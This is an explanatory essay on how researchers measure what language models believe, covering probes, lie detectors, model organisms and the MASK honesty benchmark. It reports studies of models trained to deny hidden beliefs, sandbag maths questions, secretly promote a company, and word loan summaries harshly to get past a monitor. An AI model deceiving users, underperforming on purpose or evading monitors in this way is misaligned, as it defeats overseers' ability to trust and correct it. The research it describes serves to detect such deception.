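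- a bet that wins *r* points if the event is real and loses one point otherwise;
- a cost for missing a real case that is *r* times the cost of a false alarm.

These conditions match because a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking whenever a person's credence *z* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The bet's expected value is *rz* − (1 − *z*) points, which is positive above that threshold. With *r* = 4, the threshold is 20%. The researchers used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

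Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one unobserved number between 0 and 1, the *latent belief* *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They assumed that once *z* is fixed, the answers have nothing else in common. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance of acting follows

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(*z*) = ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)]. The constant αⱼ sets how readily the model acts in general, and βⱼ sets how strongly the decision depends on *z*. For example, with α = 2.77 and β = 2, the model screens 16% of patients when *z* is 0.1, half when it is 0.2 and 75% when it is 0.3. The stated probability follows a different formula:

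stated probability ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ).

This is a distribution of values between 0 and 1 with an average of *z*. A larger φ means less scatter. If *z* is 0.3 and φ is 20, the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.10.

These formulas need to be simple because, with complicated enough formulas, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would not be evidence of a belief. Every β is required to be positive so that the model's predicted readiness to act increases with *z*, as it should if *z* represents the strength of a belief.

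The researchers estimated the constants for each language model and domain on part of the data, then turned to new cases. For each new case they observed only some of the answers and inferred *z* from them:

P(*z* | observed answers) ∝ P(*z*) × the product of Pr(*a*ₖ | *z*) over the observed answers *k*.

They used this estimate to predict the answers they had set aside. They predicted either the 13 decisions from the three probability reports or the reports from the decisions.

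### How well the number predicts

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and predictability rose roughly with general ability. The strongest models came closest to following a rule of acting whenever *z* passed a threshold, while the weaker ones became only slightly more likely to act as *z* rose.

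These results could still reflect correlations learned separately for each prompt, so Smolin and Wilder also predicted responses to kinds of instruction that the formulas had never been fitted to. They replaced the separate constants with shared ones and inserted the threshold τ from the instructions:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)].

When fitted on two of the three ways of stating the conditions, this formula could predict answers to the third. It could also predict decisions in one domain after being fitted on two others. The AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but predictions for weaker models became clearly worse. A belief should carry over in this way, because someone who thinks a patient is probably healthy should act on that opinion whether the question mentions a bet or a cost.

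The most important result for the sceptic is about the simplest method, asking the model once. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on a single stated probability with predictions based on all the other answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the other answers' improvement over guessing. For example, if guessing puts cases in the right order 50% of the time, all the other answers do so 90% of the time, and the stated probability alone does so 86% of the time, the share is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 90%. For weak models, the latent belief predicted less, and the stated probability was a much poorer summary of it.

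Neither a second latent number nor more flexible formulas noticeably improved the predictions for any of the nine models. This makes it harder to argue that the models' decisions depended on a belief that their stated probabilities left out. Caution is a partial exception, because if a model is equally cautious about every patient, the constants αⱼ account for the effect without a second number.

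### What the sceptic can still say

Smolin and Wilder's result is evidence against the thesis of missed credences. Anyone who thinks that a capable model's real credence differs from the one it states has to explain why the difference hardly shows in 13 decisions that should depend on that credence.

The sceptic's best technical point is that the latent belief, *z*, can't reveal a consistent error in the probabilities a model states, because the formula for the stated probability makes *z* its average. If a model always reported half its credence, the inferred *z* would also be half the credence. Halving would preserve the order of the values, and therefore most of the predictive success.

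The models' decisions offer a partial check on the scale of their reports. A model that reported half the probability it believed and followed its instructions would start screening patients at a *z* of 0.10 when told to use a threshold of 20%. Smolin and Wilder estimated the *z* at which models switched from not acting to acting, and for GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of thresholds or costs. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion rather than inconsistency. Risk aversion may help explain the poor results that Pal and colleagues got from older models.

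The check would be stronger if the decisions were more independent of the reports. Every prompt told the model to write its reasoning first, and most of the decision prompts contained a probability, a pay-off or a ratio of costs. A model could therefore write an estimate such as "about 15%", compare it with the threshold and decide on that basis. If models only imitate the numbers people give, the model may have imitated the same number in its report and in the reasoning behind its decision. Decisions without numbers or written reasoning would be a better test, particularly if they came up naturally during a longer task.

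A sceptic can also say that the inferred number describes the case rather than a belief. A spreadsheet that adds up a patient's risk factors could be programmed to output a probability, recommend screening and accept or decline bets. One latent number would predict all its outputs perfectly, but few people would say it believes anything. The comparison is less convincing for a system that handles patients, party games and survey experiments without separate programming for each. The experiment with shared reasoning also suggests that a model's belief about the same case differs between runs, so the inferred number isn't just a property of the case.

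The tasks were also narrow in range. The models judged uncertain events from evidence in the prompt, made a single decision about each and had no reason to mislead anyone. The result may not carry over to recalled facts, such as who directed a film, which was Keeling and Street's example. It is even weaker evidence about a model that has learned to conceal what it knows. Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that it is evidence of belief. Interpretationists will find that denial hard to understand, because they think having a belief is mostly a matter of being predictable in this way.

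### Does an internal state drive the decision?

Someone who thinks of credences as inner states will want evidence that those states cause the model's decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, studied whether models decline to answer when they are unsure. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked it the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. They warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

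GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the time. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its earlier confidence was about 77%, and a rise of ten points in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. But confidence alone scored only 0.11 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 (explains nothing) to 1 (perfect), so much of the model's behaviour depended on something else or on chance.

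To test for causation, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took one set of questions on which the model's best answer was far more probable than the option to decline, and another on which the gap was small. They used the difference between the average activations on the two sets as a direction. The model declined 66.5% of the time when they pushed its activations towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they pushed them towards high confidence. According to their analysis, 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from declining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

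The intervention clearly changed what the model did, but the 67% figure is weaker evidence about belief than it looks. The shift in probability includes the probability of the option to decline, and the model declines when that option is the most probable, so the shift and the choice to decline are partly linked by construction. The direction also came from questions sorted by how close the model was to declining, so it could represent reluctance to answer as well as doubt about the answer. A cleaner test would find a direction from questions that never offered the option to decline, then check that it changes whether the model declines, how it bets and whether it looks things up.

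The same study partly supports the sceptic. Stated confidence helped to predict when each of the four main models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities were at separating right answers from wrong ones. Activations just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either measure. The paper concludes that both measures lose part of a richer internal state. We would expect this if each measure captured only part of a model's credence, though the richer state might also include caution. The result doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's figure of 90%, which comes from newer models and from problems that included the relevant evidence.

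### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

Another line of research tests whether a model's reported beliefs fit together. Bayes' theorem says how a credence should change with new evidence. If *D* is the claim that a patient has diabetes and *E* is the evidence, the new credence should be

P(*D* | *E*) = P(*E* | *D*)P(*D*) / [P(*E* | *D*)P(*D*) + P(*E* | not *D*)P(not *D*)].

Pal and colleagues used token probabilities to measure each part of this formula separately. They measured each model's confidence that a patient had diabetes, first from a half-complete record and again after revealing the remaining measurements. The second figure typically differed from the formula's result by about 24 points for Llama and 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second figure also predicted the true diagnosis less well than the first, despite the added information.

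Some of this may come from the method. The models had to answer with a single letter for true or false, and a model that simply gives its best guess will put nearly all the probability on one letter. If extra evidence makes it put even more probability on one letter, a squared-error score penalizes its wrong guesses more. The calculation also needs the probability of a whole set of measurements given the diagnosis. That is a strange thing to ask a model for, and a bad answer would make reasonable beliefs look inconsistent.

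*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for models to take account of evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often led to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world wrongly.

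Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy patients. A patient who tests positive then has a 50% chance of being ill. A model that wrongly puts the false-alarm rate at 30%, but has the other figures right, would get 25% from Bayes' theorem. If it said 50% because it had learned how often patients who test positive are ill, its answer would be right even though its beliefs were inconsistent.

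Some inconsistencies appear only when researchers compare different conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that beliefs from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the requirement that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly consistent within a single dialogue. This might be because a model holds one set of beliefs throughout a dialogue, or because it can match new numbers to the earlier ones in its context. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that larger models also tend to break logical and probabilistic rules less often.

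Consistency among beliefs differs from consistency between beliefs and actions. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. It pays 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. The agent has spent $1.10 and will get back $1. Its beliefs break the rules of probability and cost it money, but they explain its purchases. A model can also do the opposite, by using a calculator to produce consistent probabilities and then ignoring them when it decides what to do.

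Yamin and colleagues found that, in medical tasks, language models whose reported probabilities fitted their decisions well did not necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with each other. The researchers checked whether a model's overall probability of illness equalled the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by how likely the patient was to be in each group. For example, a model might give a patient an overall risk of 20%, but also give a 50% chance that the patient smokes, with a risk of 40% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. Those last three figures imply an overall risk of 30%. The language models typically made larger errors of this kind than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no language model was consistently the best.

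Savage's theory does not allow inconsistent credences. A functionalist can allow them, and must do so to say that people have credences at all, because human judgments also break the rules of probability. On the functionalist view, adjusting a model's reports until they obey those rules might move them further from the credences that guide its decisions.

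## Checking a method when the true belief is unknown

To check a method for reading a model's beliefs, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model believes. But they can know this only by using some method for reading its beliefs, and that method needs checking too.

### How scientists checked early thermometers

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how measuring temperature posed the same problem. Scientists can't observe temperature directly, so they infer it from something they can, such as the height of mercury in a tube. The inference relies on a law that connects height with temperature, but to test that law they would already have to know the temperature. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "based on a law"). The same problem arises for bridge principles, which connect output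 probabilities with credences.

A thermometer maker could mark where the thermometer's liquid stood in freezing water and in boiling water, then divide the space between the marks evenly. The table, from NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, compares thermometer readings in degrees Celsius for three liquids.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
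| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because those points define their scales, but they differ by up to 24 degrees in between. Probes trained on labelled statements could have the same weakness. Training pushes them all towards 1 for clear truths and 0 for clear falsehoods, so their agreement on those statements doesn't show that a reading of 0.6 means a credence of 0.6.

The notes for NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lectures add that scientists had to be sure their fixed points really were fixed. Water can get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. For a language model, the best candidates for fixed points between 0 and 1 are known chances. If a prompt describes an urn with 73 red balls out of 100, a sensible model should have a credence of 0.73 that a randomly drawn ball is red. But the model may not be sensible, and a method could get this case right by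 copying the number from the prompt.

In the 1840s, the French scientist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without needing any known temperatures, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. One object can't have two temperatures at once, so at least some of the mercury readings were wrong. The air thermometers could still all have been wrong in the same way.

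Researchers can apply Regnault's test to belief by checking whether a method's results change when they vary details that shouldn't matter. Small models failed a version of this test, in which Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' confidence expressed as a number and as a label. A method that fails badly can't be measuring a single stable credence, though passing doesn't prove that a method is right.

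The comparison with thermometers has limits. Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath, but asking a model in two ways takes two prompts, and a prompt can change the belief. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a probe reading and an output probability from the same run. Developers also train models to give answers that people like, and nothing comparable affects the readings from a bath.

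The thermometers' conflicting readings also raised the question of whether there was one quantity to measure. An *operationalist* holds that each type of thermometer defines its own kind of temperature, so none of them can be wrong about it. A *conventionalist* may choose the thermometer that makes the laws of heat simplest. A *realist* thinks that temperature exists independently and that at most one of the conflicting thermometers is right. Smolin and Wilder's latent belief fits conventionalism fairly well, since they justify it by how simply it predicts a model's answers. The thesis that current methods miss a model's credence requires some realism, because a method could not miss a quantity that it defined.

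### When agreement is evidence

In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other standards, such as the time a hot object took to cool or the expansion of air. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, writes that each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement was evidence because measurements based on cooling and on the expansion of air are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

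An invented example shows how much the independence of errors matters. Two methods each classify a model as believing a claim or not. If the model believes the claim, each method reads "believes" with a probability of 0.9. If it doesn't, each still reads "believes" with a probability of 0.3. Before using either method, researchers think the two possibilities are equally likely. After one reading of "believes", the probability that the model believes the claim is

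0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

If the errors are independent and both methods read "believes", the probability is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.3²) = 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90.

If the methods share all their errors, the second reading leaves the probability at 0.75. If the second method copies the first in a random half of cases and errs independently in the rest, two readings of "believes" raise the probability to about 0.81.

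The difference grows with more methods. Each independent reading of "believes" multiplies the odds by three, so ten of them would raise even odds to 59,049 to 1. Ten readings with identical errors would raise them only to 3 to 1.

Researchers would normally estimate the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 from cases in which they know the belief, but here the belief is unknown. With three methods, they may be able to estimate the probabilities without such cases. Three yes-or-no readings can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of cases in which the model has the belief, and two such probabilities for each method. Researchers can generally solve for all seven, but only if the methods' errors are independent. They still need a further assumption to tell "believes" from "doesn't believe", such as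 that the methods are right more often than wrong. The probes of Burns and colleagues had the same ambiguity.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for current methods. Stated percentages, repeated answers and token probabilities all come from the same output probabilities, so training that makes a model sound too sure could raise the confidence measured by all three. Probes read the model's internal activations instead, but a claim that sounds plausible could still raise both a probe's score and the probability of "True". Researchers have therefore tried to create cases where they know the belief because they put it in the model.

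### A belief or a conditioned response?

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known trait, such as a hidden goal, so that they can test detection methods on it. For example, they can train a model to treat every user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. If the training works, the model has a belief that it denies having, and researchers can test whether a probe detects it.

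Smith and colleagues object that such training changes what a model does but may not give it the belief. They compare the model to a dog that has learned to whine at the door, as if it needed the toilet, so that it can play in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether the dog tries something else when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name may know that the answers are wrong, may have learned that the name changes which answer is right, or may have formed no view about the answers.

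Even elaborate behaviour can be a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might have planned to evade the monitor, or it might have learned a habit of harsher wording without representing the reason.

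Experiments with animals are easier to interpret because we know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, whereas a language model's goals are usually as unclear as its beliefs. For this reason, Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying beliefs that affect other tasks. If a model believes the user is a woman, that belief should affect how it translates a sentence or gives medical advice, even if nobody asks about gender.

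Cooney and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, point out that any such check is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if it shows in some setting, so their test set leaves out beliefs that never show. Suppose 100 models hold a hidden belief, and researchers can confirm it in only 60. A detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 8 of the other 40. It would have a measured success rate of 90% but a real rate of 62%.

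### The Institute's survey

In June 2026, Cooney's team published a survey of seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

For three families of models, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended, for example that it did badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password. One group wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

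For another three families, a learned habit could have been enough to pass the creators' checks. One model gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training text. This suggests that it had worked out the word, but it might have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

The strongest evidence came from a model trained to assume the user's gender. Its replies fitted that gender even when the questions weren't about it. But in the Institute's new tests, the version trained to treat users as women treated them as men 23% of the time.

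Many of these model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which answers questions about itself unreliably even without the extra training. When Cooney's team asked the ordinary version whether it had "a hidden objective", it answered yes, but when they asked whether it had "a secret objective", it answered no. A version trained to pursue a hidden objective gave the same two answers. When asked about four hidden behaviours that it didn't have, ordinary Llama answered that it had them 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If a detector fails on such a model, it may have missed a belief, or the model may not have had one.

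### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

The team then trained 13 model organisms of its own from two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters. Four of the hidden behaviours came from an earlier collection: avoiding requests that could harm animals, giving Anthropic researchers only praise, inventing citations on AI safety, and promoting itself over other models. Two more were assuming that the user was a woman and assuming that the user was a man. The last was deliberately failing maths questions in English but answering them normally in other languages.

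For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that told the model to think about the behaviour openly in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) but deny it in its answers. They collected replies to about 2,000 questions, had another model make small corrections, removed the system prompt and trained the original model on the result. When asked about the user's gender, a trained model would write in its reasoning that it knew the user was female, then reply that it didn't have that information.

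The researchers kept only the replies whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. But the training text had included such reasoning, so a model might write it without it reflecting anything else inside the model. The team therefore also used questions unlike those in training. One asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The two versions of Qwen used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of such cases on average. The maths models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new maths questions, including problems disguised as interview puzzles. These results are unlikely to come from a narrow reflex, but a broad habit of following the old system prompt could still explain them.

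The team compared four lie detectors:

- a *chain-of-thought judge*, a separate language model that reads the reasoning and the answer and rates how likely it is that the model lied;
- the *Apollo probe*, a classifier trained on activations from prompts that encourage honesty or deception;
- the *Did-You-Lie probe*, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?";
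- the *unrelated-questions classifier*, which uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

They first tried the detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They instructed the models to be honest or to lie when answering trivia questions that the models had got right under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

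Detection was much worse on the 13 model organisms. The table compares median results for these organisms with results for prompted lies by the Qwen models the team made them from.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
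| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the test kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. Cooney's team acknowledges that this favoured the judge. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the judge scored only 0.53.

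The fall in balanced accuracy also overstates how much information the probes lost. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, and the team set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a standard set of ordinary replies. If the Apollo probe also flagged 1% of the honest answers here, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe caught only 5% of the lies. The same probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.75, so it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Scores that depend on a threshold are generally sensitive to how it is set. When Cooney's team corrected the way an earlier study had calculated a threshold, the share of lies caught in one of that study's tests fell from 96% to 73%.

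Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. The researchers also gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts about the user's gender, with no further training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.50, so they seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training did make these lies harder for it to detect. The check covered only the lies about gender, so it doesn't show what caused the drop for the other behaviours.

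### Better probes on the same models

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results on seven of the Institute's model organisms in *Telling FIBS*. They trained several kinds of probe on FIBS, their collection of 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. The largest probe, called the *axial probe*, is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and from every token of the last exchange.

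Hollinsworth and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search;
- the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise;
- the model has done well in training that it could do well in only by learning it.

Their training data relied on the conversation itself, or on facts so well known that any competent model should have learned them. The same labels therefore work for every model. But these labels show what a model *ought* to believe, and a probe could learn to detect contradictions in the text instead of disbelief. Tests are more informative when the transcript doesn't reveal the answer.

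One such test used questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then gave the model a hint that led it to a different answer, and counted the new answer as one the model believed was false. The axial probe was nearly perfect on all but the smallest models. However, the hint referred to an answer key, which gave the model a good reason to change its mind. The probe also read the model's reply to "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", so it may have detected that the model had relied on the key, whether or not the model now believed the answer.

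On the Institute's model organisms, which allow a more direct comparison, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the probe's design explained roughly half this gap or more, depending on which layer they used for a simpler probe. They could not separate the effects of the other differences, including the training data and the choice of honest answers for comparison. They also used only the newer version of Qwen, whereas the Institute averaged over both.

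In that comparison, the model's reasoning was still in the text when the probe read its activations, so the probe could have picked up the belief from words that stated it. When the researchers removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the probe did nearly as well, with a median of 0.90 across the seven models. The better result therefore doesn't depend on reading the reasoning directly. But both studies kept only lies where the model's reasoning had revealed the belief, so the result still depends on such cases. Smith and colleagues warn that this kind of test can't show whether a probe detects deception in general or only deception that the model would put into words.

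A simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's own reply to "Did you respond truthfully?" Across the seven models and one more that they trained themselves, this method had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the axial probe. On the two models with a secret about the user's gender, it scored 0.97 and 0.96, while the probe scored 0.81 and 0.83. The output probabilities therefore largely revealed the beliefs that these models denied in words. Tests on these models can't show whether a probe would find a belief that the outputs conceal completely.

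A method can also have a high AUROC and still miss many lies. With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, and the output probabilities caught 39%.

### When a probe finds no belief

The axial probe did worst on the model trained to fail maths questions, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation. They also tested an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it also did worst on this model.

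Their explanation may be right, but if researchers can explain a missed belief by saying that there was no belief, no result could count against the probe. The evidence for their explanation is also mixed. The oracle scored 0.80, clearly better than the probe, so the activations did contain information that the probe missed. An earlier wrong answer also gives the probe text that contradicts the model's denial, and its training data contained contradictions of this kind. In the Institute's tests, this type of model had also shown its hidden behaviour more consistently than the others tested, but it did so while solving maths problems, and a model might use a goal there without recalling it in an interview.

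The most convincing test in *Telling FIBS* used a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal in only one of two situations. When the system prompt said that the user was an "enterprise" customer, the model steered users who asked about computer chips towards Bird Labs, an invented company. When the prompt said "free", the model behaved normally. It recommended Bird Labs to 158 of 159 enterprise users and to none of 159 free users. It denied having the goal in both cases, so the denial was a lie when told to enterprise users but apparently honest when told to free users.

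The axial probe caught 94% of the lies to enterprise users but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. This comes close to testing whether the probe tracks a belief, because its reading changed with the supposed belief while the words stayed the same. The user's tier alone can't explain the result, because the probe also separated these lies from the model's honest answers to other enterprise users, with an AUROC of 0.997. The probe could still be detecting an active goal rather than a belief about having one. For free users, the AUROC for the same denials was 0.75, instead of the 0.5 expected if nothing distinguished them from other honest answers, so some trace of the goal may remain when the model isn't pursuing it.

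### Facts implanted by training

Beliefs about hidden goals are complicated. A simpler option is to make a model believe something false about the world, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). This separates truth from belief, which ordinary training data for probes can't do. A probe that detects truth should give a low reading for "450°F", while a probe that detects the model's beliefs should give a high one.

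The main technique is *synthetic document finetuning*. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) described a world in which a false claim was true, and had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and research papers from that world. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they tried persuasive system prompts and direct edits to the network's weights.

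Smith and colleagues deny that this technique escapes the circle, because researchers still have to check whether the model believes the claim. Slocum's team used three kinds of check:

- *generality*: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven;
- *robustness*: whether it keeps the claim when told to doubt it, or when another model argues against it;
- *internal representation*: whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

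The model didn't consistently use claims introduced by direct edits. It applied most claims from the system prompts and the documents in related tasks, but only claims from the documents usually survived a challenge. Some models even tried to convince their opponent. Longer reasoning didn't make the models abandon these claims either. A version of Qwen trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F noted that 350°F was common advice, but still chose 450°F.

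Training on the most absurd claims gave uneven results. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. A method that tested only one of these situations would have missed the conflict. It may be better to say that this model had no single belief about gravity than to treat one of its answers as its real belief.

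Standard truth probes trained on ordinary facts classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false. This is good evidence that such probes don't simply detect truth. But the documents made the false claims more familiar, so a probe that responds to plausibility would give the same result. The behavioural checks make belief a more likely explanation, though they aren't fully independent evidence, because the same documents influenced both the model's behaviour and its activations.

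The probes also classed claims from system prompts as true, even though the model often gave them up when challenged. Slocum's team concludes that the prompts hadn't changed the model's underlying belief. But the model may have believed the prompt until it was given a better argument. How well a belief withstands challenge (its robustness) is different from how confident the believer is (her credence). A traveller may be 95% sure that her train leaves at noon and change her mind as soon as she sees the timetable. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will keep a credence of 0.5 in heads whatever arguments she hears. Robustness is a poor measure of credence, although it helps to tell a lasting belief from a brief one.

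The researchers then looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to separate truths from falsehoods, each time testing on a subject left out of training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief. The probes may have picked up on the kind of text a claim came from, since the documents contained, for instance, unusually many words that express surprise.

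*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) extended these tests by training a model to treat facts in a marked part of its prompt as if it had learned them from documents. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the beliefs were weaker than those from full training on documents and often did not last when a user repeatedly challenged them.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used a probe to predict something outside the measurement itself. It trained Qwen 3.6 27B to assert false claims and measured how far the truth still outranked each claim inside the model:

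surviving belief = (average reading for the true version − average reading for the false version) / standard deviation on unrelated prompts.

A value near zero or below means that the false claim has replaced the true one. The models that kept more belief in the truth were also more *misaligned*, meaning that they behaved worse in other ways. The paper suggests that asserting something a model doesn't fully believe causes this misalignment. If so, the probe measured something that affects behaviour. But blatant falsehoods might be harder to implant and might also teach a model to behave like an unreliable character, which would produce the same correlation even if belief played no role.

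Predictions of this kind partly avoid the circularity, because researchers can observe bad behaviour without first knowing what the model believes. But they don't show whether a reading of 0.7 means a credence of 0.7, since the implanted claims were all simply true or false. To test that, researchers could implant frequencies. They could write case reports about an invented disease, never stating a recovery rate, and train one copy of a model on reports in which 70% of patients recover and another on reports in which 30% do. If both copies are then asked about a new patient, a method that tracks credence should give a higher reading for the first copy, which should also be less willing to recommend a risky treatment. If the readings were close to 0.7 and 0.3, and the copies' decisions differed to match, the method would have passed a test at intermediate credences, which are like the temperatures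 between the fixed points, at which early thermometers disagreed.

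## What safety evaluations can say about beliefs

Developers and safety researchers already publish claims about what models believe, although nobody has yet shown that any method measures intermediate credences correctly. Some safety claims don't need such a method. For example, "the model helped with 3% of harmful requests" is only a count of replies. But "the model lied in 3% of conversations" depends on what the model believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false. Claims that a model failed a test on purpose, knew that an action broke the rules or realised that it was in a test also depend on its beliefs. The reassuring claim that a model isn't hiding a goal likewise requires some way to find out what the model believes about its goals.

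### Measuring lies with MASK

MASK is a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for honesty, and Smith and colleagues report that the developer xAI uses it in its risk management framework. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The procedure has four steps:

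1. Researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral prompts. If it is a yes-or-no proposition, they add two indirect questions about related details.
2. In a separate conversation, they give the model a *pressure prompt*, which gives it a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the replies and records which answer each one gives, if any.
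4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answers and counts a contradiction as a lie.

If the model avoids the question under pressure, or its neutral answers are inconsistent, the program doesn't count a lie. Lying also requires an intention to mislead, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues instead chose situations in which a false answer would probably mislead someone.

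Of the ten models in their main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%.

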